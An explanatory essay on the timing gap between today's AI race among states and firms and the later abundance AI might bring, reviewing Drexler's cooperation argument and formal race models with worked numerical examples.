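# The timing gap between present AI competition and future abundance

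## The argument from abundance and the objection about timing

The timing gap in AI competition is the interval between the period when governments and firms compete to build advanced AI and the later period when that AI would make people much richer. The gap is a difficulty for the hopeful argument that nobody has much reason to fight if there will soon be plenty for everyone, because the competition comes before the plenty.

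Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the case for expecting great wealth from it rests on faster research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimated that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once machine labour rivals human labour, they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Over the last century, such progress added about 1% a year to average incomes, enough to multiply them by roughly 2.7. AI and robotic labour in production, perhaps thousands of assistants per person, could then multiply incomes much further. The resulting very large rise in total resources is usually called abundance, and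 the standard example is a thousandfold rise.

States and firms have reasons to compete over AI before it creates abundance. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out the case for racing in order to attack it. Superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival, so a state that believes this cannot comfortably come second. Firms have a similar commercial worry. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits rise with their own capability and fall with the rival's. Each may be reluctant to slow down because it expects the other to press ahead. This produces a race, in which each party speeds up AI development because it fears coming second or hopes to gain from coming first. Most technologies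 never produced a race that mattered much. As Scott Alexander points out in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Edison got rich from electricity, but every developed country now has it. Katzke and Futerman likewise think that AI that spread gradually would leave rivals at rough parity. Fierce competition therefore makes sense only if a lead in AI is unusually valuable or durable.

According to the argument from abundance, the parties should still share, because the more someone already has, the less a further gain is worth to them. In an economy a thousand times larger, each side could have far more than it has today with only a modest share. Taking everything instead of a large share would add little that anyone wants, and attempting it would risk war. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, concluded that trying to take everything is a bad bet given the conflict it provokes. MacAskill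 and Moorhouse apply this argument to the United States and China, for whom a smaller fraction of an enormous total could exceed anything they should expect from winning. Alexander goes further and supposes that whoever controls the world after such a change will have so much surplus that dividing it won't feel pressing.

The objection about timing has no standard statement, but one can reconstruct it. Rivalry is likely to be strongest during the transition from today's systems to widely deployed transformative AI, because the outcome is still open and the large surplus does not yet exist for anyone to share. During this transition, governments and firms choose between racing and restraint, which means slowing, limiting or forgoing development that they could otherwise carry out. They therefore make this choice before abundance could reward restraint.

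Parts of this objection appear in published work. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives. It also lists the assumptions behind the hopeful view, including that people find forecasts of vast wealth credible enough to act on now. The argument in Drexler's talk depends on decision-makers looking far enough ahead to consider the whole expansion. In a later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he adds that they must face, in effect, a single decision about it, whereas a race consists of many smaller decisions about the next model or data centre. The wealth may also arrive well after the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse say explicitly that they are not claiming average incomes would double within a decade, because inventions take time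 to spread through an economy.

The objection contains four claims, any of which could be true without the others. Decision-makers may discount a distant payoff. The winner may not hand over the share it promised. The trailing party may by then be too weak to claim it. A larger future prize may also make people try harder to win it now.

### The wait

A discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a decision-maker gives to a payoff one period later. Suppose a government can race and gain an advantage worth 30 to it now, or hold back and receive a share of abundance worth 100 in fifteen years. If its discount factor is 0.9 a year, the later share is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁵, or about 21, today, and the government races. At 0.95, the share is worth about 46, and the government holds back. Doubt also lowers the present value of the share. If the more patient government thinks the abundance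 has only an even chance of arriving, the value falls from 46 to 23, and it races too.

These numbers measure value to the government, not money, so a thousandfold rise in resources does not by itself offset discounting. The argument from abundance relies on diminishing returns to show that sharing sacrifices little value, but they also keep the promised share from growing a thousandfold in value.

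A president who leaves office in three years has reason to discount a distant payoff heavily, and so does a firm that may not survive to collect it. The length of the wait also matters. If it is six years rather than fifteen, the share of 100 is worth 53 even at a discount factor of 0.9, which is enough to justify restraint. This part of the objection should therefore seem weaker to someone who expects a century of progress in a decade than to someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did.

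### A promise that the winner can break

A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. For example, suppose a householder has a leaking roof and the builder wants full payment in advance. Both gain if she pays and he does the job, but once he has the money, he would earn more by starting on somebody else's roof than by finishing hers. She expects this and doesn't pay, so the roof keeps leaking. Impatience isn't the obstacle, since she would happily wait until spring if she believed he would turn up.

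In a deal between rivals in an AI race, the trailing party, the one behind in AI capability, holds back first, and the leader owes it a share later. In between comes a power shift, a change in what each could obtain by force or competition if the deal broke down. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how this shift undoes a bargain that looks attractive beforehand. While nobody knows who will win, the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, so both could gain by binding themselves to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to make that commitment.

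A party that foresees this will not wait for it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and conflicts over issues that affect future bargaining power share a mechanism, in which a large, rapid shift in the distribution of power can lead to war. A state that expects to become much weaker has a reason to act before that happens. In an AI race, that could mean faster development or even an attack. Katzke and Futerman warn that a state that feared for its nuclear deterrent might attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival finished development.

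Alexander's picture of abundance suggests that the winner would have little reason to refuse to share, since it would give up almost nothing by doing so. He thinks that Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all have enough decency to let other people enjoy the surplus. He may be right about housing or medicine, but the winner would be most tempted to withhold a share large enough to let the recipient rearm, because granting it would make the winner less secure. Drexler concedes in his later essay that the value people place on power over others remains a problem for his argument. A government deciding whether to hold back in the AI competition would also have to judge a foreign ruler's decency years ahead, with little recourse if it judged wrongly.

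### A trailing party too weak to collect

People keep many promises they would rather break, because the other side can punish them. A builder who has been paid in advance still has a reason to finish the work, because the householder can sue. Whether the leader would keep its promise therefore depends on its temptation to break it and on what the trailing party could still do about a breach.

Nuclear retaliation now protects a state that is behind in other respects, but superintelligence of the kind Katzke and Futerman consider would remove that protection. A state could also lose its leverage without any weapon being involved. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a country or company that turns a temporary lead into lasting dominance by being first to build industry in space. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so industry in space could become far larger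 than all industry on Earth. The leader would not need to attack anyone or even make anyone poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which increased its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and remains powerful largely because of that land.

Being the weaker party is a problem even when the winner is honest. An agreement to share the benefits of AI leaves much open, including which benefits count, who measures them, and what the recipient may do with them. After a large power shift, the stronger side will settle disputes over these terms. The trailing party could receive everything the leader sincerely believes it owes and still get much less than it thought it had bargained for.

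### A larger prize and more effort to win it

A contest is a competition in which effort raises a party's chance of winning a prize but does not enlarge the prize. When two companies lobby for a single broadcasting licence, their lobbying adds nothing to the licence's value, but they will hire more lobbyists if the licence is more valuable. If the winner of an AI race takes everything, telling governments to expect thousandfold wealth might make them race harder, because they would be competing for a much larger prize.

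*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), an analysis of coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, accepts that an actor who expects to win might rationally prefer the race to a cooperative outcome in which it has to limit or share its gains. It responds that a hasty winner runs the same risk of losing control of the technology as anyone else, and that nobody, including the current leaders, can know who will win. This is a good reason for the parties to stop together but a weaker reason for any one of them to stop alone, since the danger would remain and a rival would be more likely to win.

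How much a larger prize raises effort depends on what the prize is. If it is consumption, diminishing returns should weaken the effect, because few people would risk a war to go from a hundred times their present income to two hundred. Rank and control over other people are different, because one side's gain is the other's loss however rich both become. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* therefore treats it as a contestable assumption that people care more about what they have than about how they compare with others. The claim that a larger prize raises effort is thus strongest for governments that see AI as a route to supremacy and weakest for those that mainly want growth.

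### Why the claims need different remedies

If governments discount abundance because it is far off, more patience would help, as would bringing some of the gains forward. But patience doesn't help if the winner can break its promise to share. Even a government with a discount factor of 1, which values a payoff in twenty years as much as one tomorrow, would refuse to give up an advantage for a share it never expects to receive. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* includes a proposal for the United States to find ways to commit credibly to respecting other countries' sovereignty and to benefit sharing, which means giving others part of the gains from AI without changing the balance of power much. Other countries would then feel less need to race. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI itself could eventually help, for instance through treaties that verifiably bind each side's automated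 forces, but that help might arrive only after the power shift it was meant to guard against.

If the trailing party will be too weak to collect what it was promised, a sincere promise is not enough. It also needs some capability or control right that survives the transition. Such power sharing changes the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. A leader will usually be more reluctant to share power than to promise money, because sharing power gives up some of its lead. To reduce competition, the parties would have to limit the gains available only to the winner, for example by agreeing on rules for resources in space before anyone can reach them.

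Householders commonly pay builders in stages to solve a similar problem, and an AI bargain could work the same way. Each instalment would come soon, so the trailing party would discount it less, and if the leader missed one, the trailing party could end its restraint. This arrangement fails if a single stage brings such a large jump in capability that the leader can stop delivering instalments without consequences.

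Some changes that weaken one claim strengthen another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lower discount rate (a discount factor nearer 1) favours a measured pace over racing, because patient firms have more to lose from a possible disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the future instead holds a prize for a single winner, patience raises the prize's present value and could intensify the contest. A short transition also has opposing effects. It shortens the wait, so discounting matters less, but it makes the power shift more abrupt, which Powell found dangerous.

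## Drexler's case for cooperation before a thousandfold expansion

Eric Drexler has argued since 2018 that the prospect of a vast expansion of resources could turn rivals towards cooperation. His central example is a thousandfold expansion. In *About the Author*, Drexler says he is a Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and formerly worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He calls his idea "Paretotopian goal alignment", meaning the alignment of the goals of people and states, not of AI systems. An outcome is Pareto-preferred if it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A Paretotopian future is one that almost everyone today would strongly prefer to the present.

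The core argument hardly changed between the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* and the August 2024 essay. But the essay adds several qualifications, some in footnotes, that matter a good deal for timing.

### From a fixed total to a thousandfold one

Suppose two parties each hold half of a fixed total of 1, so one can gain only if the other loses. Drexler measures the utility of a holding by its logarithm, which means that going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much utility as going from $100 million to $200 million. If one party raises its share from 0.5 to 0.9, its utility rises by ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. The other party's share falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and its utility falls by about 1.61. The loss is larger than the gain, but the parties' interests are still opposed.

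If the total grows by half, to 1.5, an equal split gives each party 0.75, and both gain 0.41. But if one party takes 90%, the other is left with 0.15, less than a third of what it had at the start. Drexler accepts that an expansion of this size, though large compared with ordinary growth, leaves strong reasons to be greedy and to fear the other side's greed.

With a total of 1,000, an equal split gives each party 500 and a gain of 6.91. Even a party left with 10% would hold 100, which is 200 times its original holding. The main contrast in the 2018 talk is that if one side takes 90% after a moderate expansion, the other is ruined, but if it takes 90% after an enormous one, both are far ahead of where they began.

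The 2024 essay concludes that the difference between 50% and 90% comes to seem relatively small. In this logarithmic model, though, the absolute difference does not shrink. Going from 500 to 900 is worth ln 1.8, or 0.59, the same as going from 0.5 to 0.9. Drexler recognises this difficulty in a footnote, where he notes that most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. He takes this to show that a fixed logarithmic formula misses how people see large gains from where they now stand. That is plausible for personal consumption, but the argument can hold without it, because a thousandfold expansion also changes how much each party has to lose.

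### How much risk a grab is worth

Suppose a party can accept an equal share or try to grab 90%. If the grab fails, the party ends up where it started, with 0.5, and misses the expansion. Measured from that starting point, sharing a total of Q is worth ln Q, a successful grab is worth ln Q + 0.59, and a failed one is worth nothing. The grab is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of failure is below

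0.59 / (ln Q + 0.59).

When the total is 1.5, the party should attempt the grab even if its chance of failure is as high as 59%. When the total is 1,000, that limit falls to 8%. The extra 40% of the total is worth as much to the party as before, but the party would be risking a gain of 6.91 to get it.

Drexler's last step is to add the cost of the conflict that a grab would provoke, which could include global destruction. A failed grab might then leave a party much worse off than before. It might also have a milder result, in which the expansion goes ahead but the rival gets most of it. The highest chance of failure worth accepting depends heavily on which of these outcomes the party expects:

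| What a failed grab leaves the party | Total stays at 1 | Total grows to 1.5 | Total grows to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its original holding of 0.5 | Any chance short of certainty | 59% | 8% |
| A tenth of its original holding | 20% | 18% | 6% |
| 10% of the total, while the rival takes 90% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

If failure means a ruinous war, the party is already cautious when resources are fixed, and the prospect of abundance makes it only somewhat more cautious. If failure means that the rival takes 90%, abundance makes no difference, because every possible outcome grows by the same factor and that factor cancels out under logarithmic utility.

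Drexler's argument therefore works only if a failed grab for a larger share would put the expansion at risk. He comes close to saying so in a later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which compares the value of a larger share with the parties' common interest in achieving the expansion rather than "risking its loss". A war that destroyed power stations and chip factories could lose the expansion for everyone, and so could an AI system that escaped human control, but a race that ended with the other side in front might not. A government that fears defeat in the race more than a shared disaster would get little reassurance from the prospect of a thousandfold expansion.

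The result also depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. A party that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would accept a 44% chance of failure even at a total of 1,000, if failure returned it to its starting point. But Drexler notes that people can satisfy some desires completely. A party with no use for more than 500 would have no reason to risk anything for 900.

### One large decision or many small ones

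These calculations compare the world before the expansion with the world after it, so they depend on the single decision that Drexler requires in the 2024 essay. He repeats this condition in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*.

The model shows why Drexler insists that the parties cooperate before the expansion. A thousandfold expansion equals about 17 successive expansions of 50%. Suppose the parties negotiate each one separately, starting from equal holdings, and a party whose grab fails loses only its share of that round's growth. The tolerable chance of failure is then 59% in every round. The parties could reach abundance without ever facing the choice in which only an 8% risk is acceptable.

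A more far-sighted party would see that a fight in the third round could also destroy the gains from the remaining fourteen. It would then treat the expansion as one decision again, even though it arrives in pieces. How far ahead a party looks is at least as important as whether growth is smooth. Drexler notes that world output has typically grown by around 3.5% a year. At that rate, a 50% expansion takes 12 years and a thousandfold one takes about 200. No government plans two centuries ahead, so AI would have to bring the expansion much sooner. For it to happen within ten years, total resources would have to double every year.

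The single-step assumption is in some tension with Drexler's later account of how cooperation would come about. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) writes that realistic routes from an arms race to mutual security must be incremental, even if AI makes the increments very fast. The two positions are compatible if governments take small steps on security while considering the whole expansion. But a ministry deciding whether to approve one more data centre is likely to focus on what it will gain from it next year. Gains that arrive in increments could reward the ministry for holding back, but they would not by themselves make it consider the whole expansion.

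### Adding a delay

Drexler's model doesn't include time, so this extension is an illustration with invented numbers, not his own calculation. Suppose that the thousandfold total arrives only after a wait, and that a failed grab again leaves the party where it started. If the equal share and the grabbed share would both arrive at the end of the wait, discounting doesn't affect the choice, because it reduces their values, 6.91 and 7.50, in the same proportion. The tolerable chance of failure stays at 8% whether the wait is two years or fifty.

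Discounting matters if racing also pays something now, such as a military advantage or a larger share of the market. Let this immediate gain be worth 0.1, roughly the value of having 10% more resources, and suppose the party keeps it even if the grab later fails. At a discount rate of 15% a year, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.87, an immediate 0.1 is worth as much as 0.40 in ten years' time or 1.64 in twenty. It adds that amount to the 0.59 that the party hopes to gain from a larger share:

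- after a 10-year wait, the tolerable chance of failure is (0.59 + 0.40) / 7.50, or 13%;
- after a 20-year wait, it is (0.59 + 1.64) / 7.50, or 30%.

If the wait were a little over 30 years, the party would race even if it were certain that racing would make it miss the expansion. A small benefit today can therefore offset much of the effect of an enormous later one if the delay is long and the decision-maker is impatient. A discount rate of 15% is high for a government planning a railway, but perhaps not for a leader with little time left in office.

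The cost of conflict can offset this, because a war would probably come well before abundance. If a failed grab also causes an immediate utility loss of 2.3, equivalent to losing nine-tenths of a party's holdings, the tolerable chance of failure with a 20-year wait drops from 30% to 5%. The prospect of abundance accounts for little of this drop, since the figure would be 6% if the parties expected no expansion at all. When the wealth is far enough away, a government's caution comes mainly from the risk of war, much as it already does for governments with nuclear weapons.

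### "Understood in advance"

The 2024 essay claims that AI could reshape incentives only if people have "understood in advance" what it makes possible. This is a demanding condition. If a leader gives the thousandfold expansion one chance in ten and otherwise expects growth of 50%, the tolerable chance of failure is 36%, assuming no delay and no immediate gain from racing. It falls to 14% at even odds and 8% if the leader is certain of the expansion. The leader therefore has to take the prospect seriously, but does not have to be certain of it.

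Drexler thought in 2018 that governments were nowhere near doing so. His talk relies on the idea of an Overton window, the range of views that a community treats as reasonable at a given time. He complained that the technologies policymakers found credible did not overlap at all with those that physics and engineering made realistic. He proposed starting with plausible versions of the same developments. For instance, officials who would dismiss energy on the scale of the solar system might discuss very cheap solar power, which would raise many of the same policy questions.

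Drexler did not expect these discussions to change policy immediately. Experts from rival countries would work out draft agreements through track-two diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks alongside the formal ones. Later, when AI was visibly on the verge of explosive growth, governments would get what he called a "hard shove" from reality. They would see that their old assumptions had failed and find an alternative ready to use, and each side would know that the other understood it too.

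Drexler has made his answer to the timing gap more explicit over time. In *Rethinking Our Options*, he accepts that competition narrows the choices available in the near term, while later capabilities widen them. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) recommends a late pivot, in which rival powers go on competing for now, prepare plans for cooperation, and switch when the dangers of competing become too great to ignore. Drexler considers proposals to reverse current trends today unrealistic, though he thinks adjustments are possible and desirable. His argument from abundance therefore mainly describes a choice he hopes governments will make near the end of the transition, rather than predicting that they will race less now.

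The pivot would have to happen when abundance is close enough for leaders to believe in it, but neither side can yet be confident of winning. Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, gives reasons to think that this uncertainty will last. Research advances in unexpected directions, new weapons perform unpredictably in combat, and states often do not know what their rivals know. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. But he believes that the eventual growth in productive capacity is fairly predictable, so a government could in principle be unsure who will lead next year and still be confident that there will be far more to share later.

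If that uncertainty lifted, the period for a pivot could end in conflict. Like Katzke and Futerman, Drexler warns that a nuclear power might attack if it believed it was losing. It might, for example, set off a nuclear explosion high above the sea off its rival's coast, which could disable data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone. He also thinks the shift in military postures might take years, or only months in a fast scenario. A shift within months would leave little time to check whether the other side had really changed course.

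Drexler gives an order of events but no dates, so officials would find it harder to prepare for this period than if they knew roughly when to expect it. In his sequence, provably secure software comes first, followed by tools for verification. Large productive capacity comes later because factories are harder to develop than software. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *how and why to read drexler on ai* disagree about how much his foresight is worth. One thinks his record of long-term prediction is extremely poor. Another credits him with foreseeing a global hypertext system in 1986, but says he has almost entirely stopped predicting when technologies will arrive. The missing dates do not weaken his claims about what is possible, but they make those claims hard to use for a government that must weigh a share of future wealth against an advantage it could have now.

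### Status, power and security

Drexler's model deals with resources, and he concedes that rivals care about other things. He argues that great wealth can coexist with the existing status hierarchy. In the 2018 talk, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the world's poor have orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who care about keeping their place, but it would do less for a government that wants to overtake another or fears being overtaken.

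The model can include concern for rank by assuming that a party values a given percentage increase in the ratio of its wealth to its rival's as highly as the same percentage increase in its own wealth. Taking 90% would raise that ratio from 1:1 to 9:1, which adds ln 9, or 2.20, to the value of winning. If total wealth grows a thousandfold, this raises the tolerable chance of failure from 8% to 29%. Drexler concedes that the wish for power over others remains a problem, and he says the payoffs he uses in *Coercive Cooperation* may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an adversary or recovering sacred national soil.

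Security is a separate difficulty because a state that doesn't want to dominate its rival may still fear being dominated. *Coercive Cooperation* assigns each side a payoff of 95 if both cooperate. If one seeks domination while the other cooperates, the first receives 100, only 5 more than from mutual cooperation, and the second loses 100. If both seek domination, each faces an uncertain result ranging from a great victory to a catastrophe. Drexler says that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate, and he blames states' failure to cooperate on a belief that mutual security is technically impossible.

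Given these numbers, mutual confidence matters more than that suggests. Abundance has reduced the reward for betraying a cooperative rival to only 5 points. But a state that cooperates with a rival bent on domination is certain to lose 100, while competing gives it some chance of avoiding that loss. Competing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. This makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best individual choice leads to a result that both dislike. A larger total could shrink the 5 points further without reducing the fear of losing 100. Drexler himself says in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security".

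Drexler would address the fear by strengthening defence. If AI allowed both sides to build defensive systems in very large numbers, and to verify that these were not weapons of attack, a state could no longer be destroyed for cooperating. To bring a reluctant rival along, he suggests that the side that sees the opportunity first apply pressure, preferably by warning of dangers that the arms race creates for both sides rather than by threatening punishment. Defence contractors and intelligence agencies would have new systems to build and monitor, so they would lose less than under a treaty that simply stopped the arms race. In terms of the earlier illustration, this would reduce the immediate gain that a government gives up by cooperating.

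The weak point is again the order of events. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, overwhelming deployment of verifiably defensive systems comes last, because it depends on secure software, verification and large-scale production. Drexler expects governments to build confidence before then through smaller steps, such as joint work on safety standards and verification methods. But *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists as an open question which concrete actions would count as steps towards a Paretotopian world. Until the defences exist, even a government certain that abundance is coming can have good reason to fear what its rival will do before it arrives.

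## What models of an AI race say about a prize that arrives later

Drexler's payoffs give each choice a fixed result. In other formal models of an AI race, the result depends on how fast each side develops AI, how dangerous that speed is, and what the loser can still do afterwards. These models can therefore help show when a later prize restrains the parties and when it makes them hurry.

An early example is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams can improve their chances of building advanced AI first by taking fewer precautions, and each team decides once how careful to be. The danger grows with the value of coming first and the number of teams. It also grows when teams know how far along their rivals are, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that taking fewer precautions might put it ahead.

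### Pausing out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked when self-interest alone would lead two states to stop developing superintelligence. Each state either pauses or races. Racing improves its chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. If the winner keeps control, it receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of C, measured relative to the value of a safe win. Unlike Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Roussel and colleagues let this loss exceed the value of winning, so a state in their model can fear a loss of control more than losing the race.

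Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. Under the paper's formulas, both states race if C is below about 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If W falls to 0.7, these thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is far ahead, it may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the trailing state races because cutting corners is its best hope of overtaking.

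Katzke and Futerman believe that states are in the middle range, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that an AI able to defeat any army would also threaten the survival of a state that lost control of it, so anyone who thinks superintelligence is worth racing for should also think the race is extremely dangerous.

Roussel and colleagues suggest that states may be moving towards a pause. They cite open letters from researchers, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But a government can fund a safety institute and still race, so funding one is weak evidence of how it would weigh the risk of disaster against the risk of losing. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

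### A prize at the end of the race

The states in that game choose once and don't wait for anything. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race that lasts for months or years. Three AI labs divide their computing power between research on more capable AI, research on safety, and services for customers. The safety share is fixed at 5%. Each lab chooses one share for capability research and keeps to it throughout what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field.

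A higher research share gets a lab to the end sooner, but it reaches each level of capability with less knowledge about safety. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the payoffs of all three. If there is no catastrophe, every lab ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. Customer revenue along the way doesn't count. A lab's expected payoff is therefore

chance that no lab causes a catastrophe × discount for the wait × (B + chance of winning × 3B).

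Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. If one lab finishes a year before two equally fast rivals, its chance rises from 33% to 55%. If all three speed up together, no lab's chance changes, but they all face more danger.

Gan then asks how much another month of delay must improve safety for a lab to accept it. He measures safety by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly catastrophe rates over the period. At the racing pace, a month's delay reduces this sum by 0.083, or 8.3 percent in his units, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

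Each lab discounts the future by 0.25 percent a month. If the three labs decided together, they would accept a month's delay for a hazard reduction of only 0.25 percent. A lab deciding alone bears the whole loss from its delay but counts only a third of the hazard this removes, since the rest of the benefit goes to its rivals. It therefore requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 percent. Gan calls this neglect of the danger to others the hazard externality. The remaining 7.5 percent comes from the contest, because a lab that delays alone also becomes less likely to win the prize.

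The three racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would put in only 0.06%, finish in 69 months and face a 6% chance. They could still finish with so small a share because Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months.

These are scenario values, not estimates of what real labs will do. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose a research share of 50%. The 7.5% is therefore the amount the contest must contribute to produce a race at that speed. The calculation still shows that, under these assumptions, impatience and neglected danger could not produce such a race by themselves. If the takeoff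 period is shorter than about 13 months, or the catastrophe risk at full speed is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, reproduces the 50% share.

How much of the danger comes from the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes only the contest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. If he removes only the hazard externality, it falls to 33%. Each makes the other worse, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every benefit of speed, including its better odds of winning. Whichever he removes first therefore accounts for more of the gap between racing and the common rule:

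| Share of the gap due to the contest | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Hazard externality removed first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

Discounting does little to slow these labs. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, the prize loses about 4% of its value over 18 months and 16% over 69 months. Since the labs receive nothing until the end, a higher discount rate would make them hurry more. A commercial prize that is years away can therefore intensify competition now if speed improves a lab's chance of winning it.

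Restraint by one lab reduces the risk only modestly. If only one lab adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Requiring more safety spending also has a limited effect. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would still be 54%. An agreement that covers safety audits but not speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, would not remove the labs' incentive to hurry.

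### Firms that can watch and respond

In Gan's model, labs can't change speed when a rival does. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can adjust their speed at any time, from 0 (a complete stop) to 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is below the threshold, but once that firm passes it, a disaster can end both firms' profits.

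Racing means developing at full speed all the time. Under pacing, firms tied at the safety threshold advance only as fast as the threshold rises. If they are slightly above it, they stop until the threshold catches up. If one firm is behind the other, it races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait. The leader may refuse if safety is very far behind, because it would give up too much growth by waiting.

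Three quantities determine which pattern can last. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises, with α larger than β. The effective hazard is the constant disaster rate that would make racing as costly as the changing rate in the model. The results fall into three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last.
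- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and all-out racing cannot.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms would gain if they both raced instead of pacing. If the danger costs less than that, even a firm that trusted its rival would race. The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing also loses ground.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, and both firms would be better off pacing. But if the rival never slows down, a leader with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3396 by waiting and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races if it expects its rival to race, as in the trust dilemma.

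Faster safety progress favours pacing because the firms give up less growth by staying safe. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the limits in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience helps only when the hazard rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, a lower discount rate has no effect on which pattern can last.

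Visible capabilities help sustain pacing because they shorten the time in which a firm can cheat. Suppose a firm starts racing and its new capabilities stay hidden for a year. By the time its rival notices, the firm has a lead of 1 − g years of full-speed progress, or half a year when g is 0.5. The rival can start racing too, but it can't recover the lost ground. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside AI firms could shorten it.

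Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing a rival's progress made a race more dangerous. In their model, each team makes a single decision and uses the information to judge how many corners to cut. When firms can keep responding to each other, they can also use it to catch and punish cheating. Monitoring is therefore more likely to help a real agreement if it starts early and continues than if it reveals who is ahead just before the finish.

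The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn profits throughout, so they can benefit from restraint without waiting for a prize. The model also assumes that a trailing firm can always race again and reduce the leader's profits. That threat would be much weaker against a leader with superintelligence and the power to shut its rival out.

### If the prize becomes much larger

None of these models includes a sudden thousandfold rise in wealth, but changing their payoffs shows what such a rise might do. In Gan's model, the pace depends on the size of the winner's prize relative to the business that every surviving lab keeps, so multiplying both by 1,000 still leaves the labs finishing in 18 months.

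If the business that every lab keeps grows a thousandfold while the winner's prize stays the same, the contest has almost no effect on how the labs behave. The contest's contribution to the hazard reduction a lab requires falls from 7.5% to about 0.015%. The labs take about 55 months, with a 12% chance of catastrophe. But if the winner's prize grows from three times the ordinary business to nine times, the labs put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk rises to 81%.

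The moratorium model gives a similar result. Suppose the harm from losing control is three times the benefit of a safe win (C = 3). With equal states and a winner who takes everything, both would pause if each trusted the other. If the value of winning doubles and the harm stays the same, C falls to 1.5, just below the threshold of 1.6, and both race. If the loser receives half of the doubled prize, the threshold falls to about 0.3 and mutual restraint becomes possible again, so the larger total helps here only because the loser shares in it.

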